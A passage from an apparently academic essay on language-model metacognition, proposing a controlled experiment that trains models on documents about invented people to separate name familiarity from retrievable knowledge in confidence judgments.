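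The table also shows why comparing wrong associates with nothing isn't enough. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, J was higher when a model kept giving the same wrong answer than when its wrong answers varied. Suppose 80% of the questions with a repeated wrong answer were about familiar subjects, compared with 20% of those with varied answers. Cue familiarity alone would then give an average J of 0.68 for the repeated answers (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and 0.32 for the varied ones.

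Real results would be less tidy than these values. Familiarity and accessibility might each add to J without one controlling the other. In that case, a wrong associate would raise the log-odds of J by about the same amount for familiar and obscure subjects, whereas in the two-stage model it would raise them mainly for familiar ones.

Filling the cells from a model's existing knowledge is also difficult. A researcher could sample 20 answers to each question and sort the questions by whether the answers are mostly right, mostly the same wrong answer, or scattered. But a model always produces some word, so scattered answers are only a rough proxy for retrieving nothing. Obscure subjects rarely have strong wrong associates, so one of the most informative cells would be nearly empty.

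### Training on invented people

Researchers who have a model's training text can count mentions of a name separately from mentions of a fact. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for doing this, reports that the number of passages containing both the subject and the answer predicts a model's accuracy better than the subject's Wikipedia page views do. But in real text, the people with the most mentions also tend to have the most recorded facts. A researcher who invents the people can set the number of mentions and the number of facts independently.

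For example, the training text could contain the following numbers of documents about each invented person, with questions about birthplaces at the end. A "misleading city" is one where the person was not born but did something else, such as give a concert.

| Cell | Documents with the name | With the birthplace | With a misleading city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, right answer | 200 | 20 | 0 |
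| Familiar, wrong associate | 200 | 0 | 20 |
| Familiar, nothing | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Obscure, right answer | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Obscure, wrong associate | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Obscure, nothing | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The model reads the birthplace equally often for a familiar and an obscure person, but sees the familiar name ten times as often.

Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, built much of what such an experiment needs, although they were studying memorisation, not self-knowledge. They had GPT-4o invent events, write about each one in the style of news articles, social media, encyclopedias, corporate documents and blogs, and then write questions about the documents. They tested models only on questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer without reading the document. They trained Llama and Gemma models on the documents but never on the questions, so a model couldn't succeed by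 recognising the questions, as it could in Park and colleagues' experiment.

After training, their models did better on multiple-choice questions about the events they had read about, but improved almost as much on events left out of the training text. The models may have learned what GPT-4o's fiction tends to be like, and the documents about different events may have overlapped. In the six-cell experiment, the same leak would let a model guess some birthplaces it had never read. Assigning the cities at random would mostly prevent this. Training a second copy of the model with the familiar and obscure names swapped would show whether some names simply look more familiar than others.

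The form of the text matters too. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that models trained on structured outlines of the events learned the outlines almost perfectly but improved least on the questions. So a model might memorise a sentence that gives someone's birthplace and still be unable to answer a question about it. The researcher would have to test which answers the model can produce before assigning questions to cells. The proportion of fiction also needs care. Kirchenbauer and colleagues mixed 5% fiction with 95% ordinary web text because, when fiction made up half or more of the mix, the models appeared to memorise the wording without learning anything they could use elsewhere.

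Training can also disturb the judgment itself, as Fu and colleagues' intensive trivia training did, so comparing the six cells within one trained model is safer than comparing J before and after training. Even then, a name that appeared 200 times in a short period of extra training may not affect the model in the same way as one that appeared throughout its original training.

The hardest problem is what to put in the 180 additional documents about a familiar person. If they describe the person's friends, habits or work, they give the model more to retrieve, and on Koriat's account this can raise the judgment even though none of it concerns a birthplace. Lists of names would contain less information, but a model might memorise them as lists and fail to recognise the names elsewhere. A researcher could try both kinds of text and decode the name's activation in each case to see how much the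 model had associated with it. If J rose with additional mentions while those associations stayed the same, familiarity would have an effect of its own. If every method of making a name more familiar also gave the model more to retrieve, the sceptic's argument would be much stronger.
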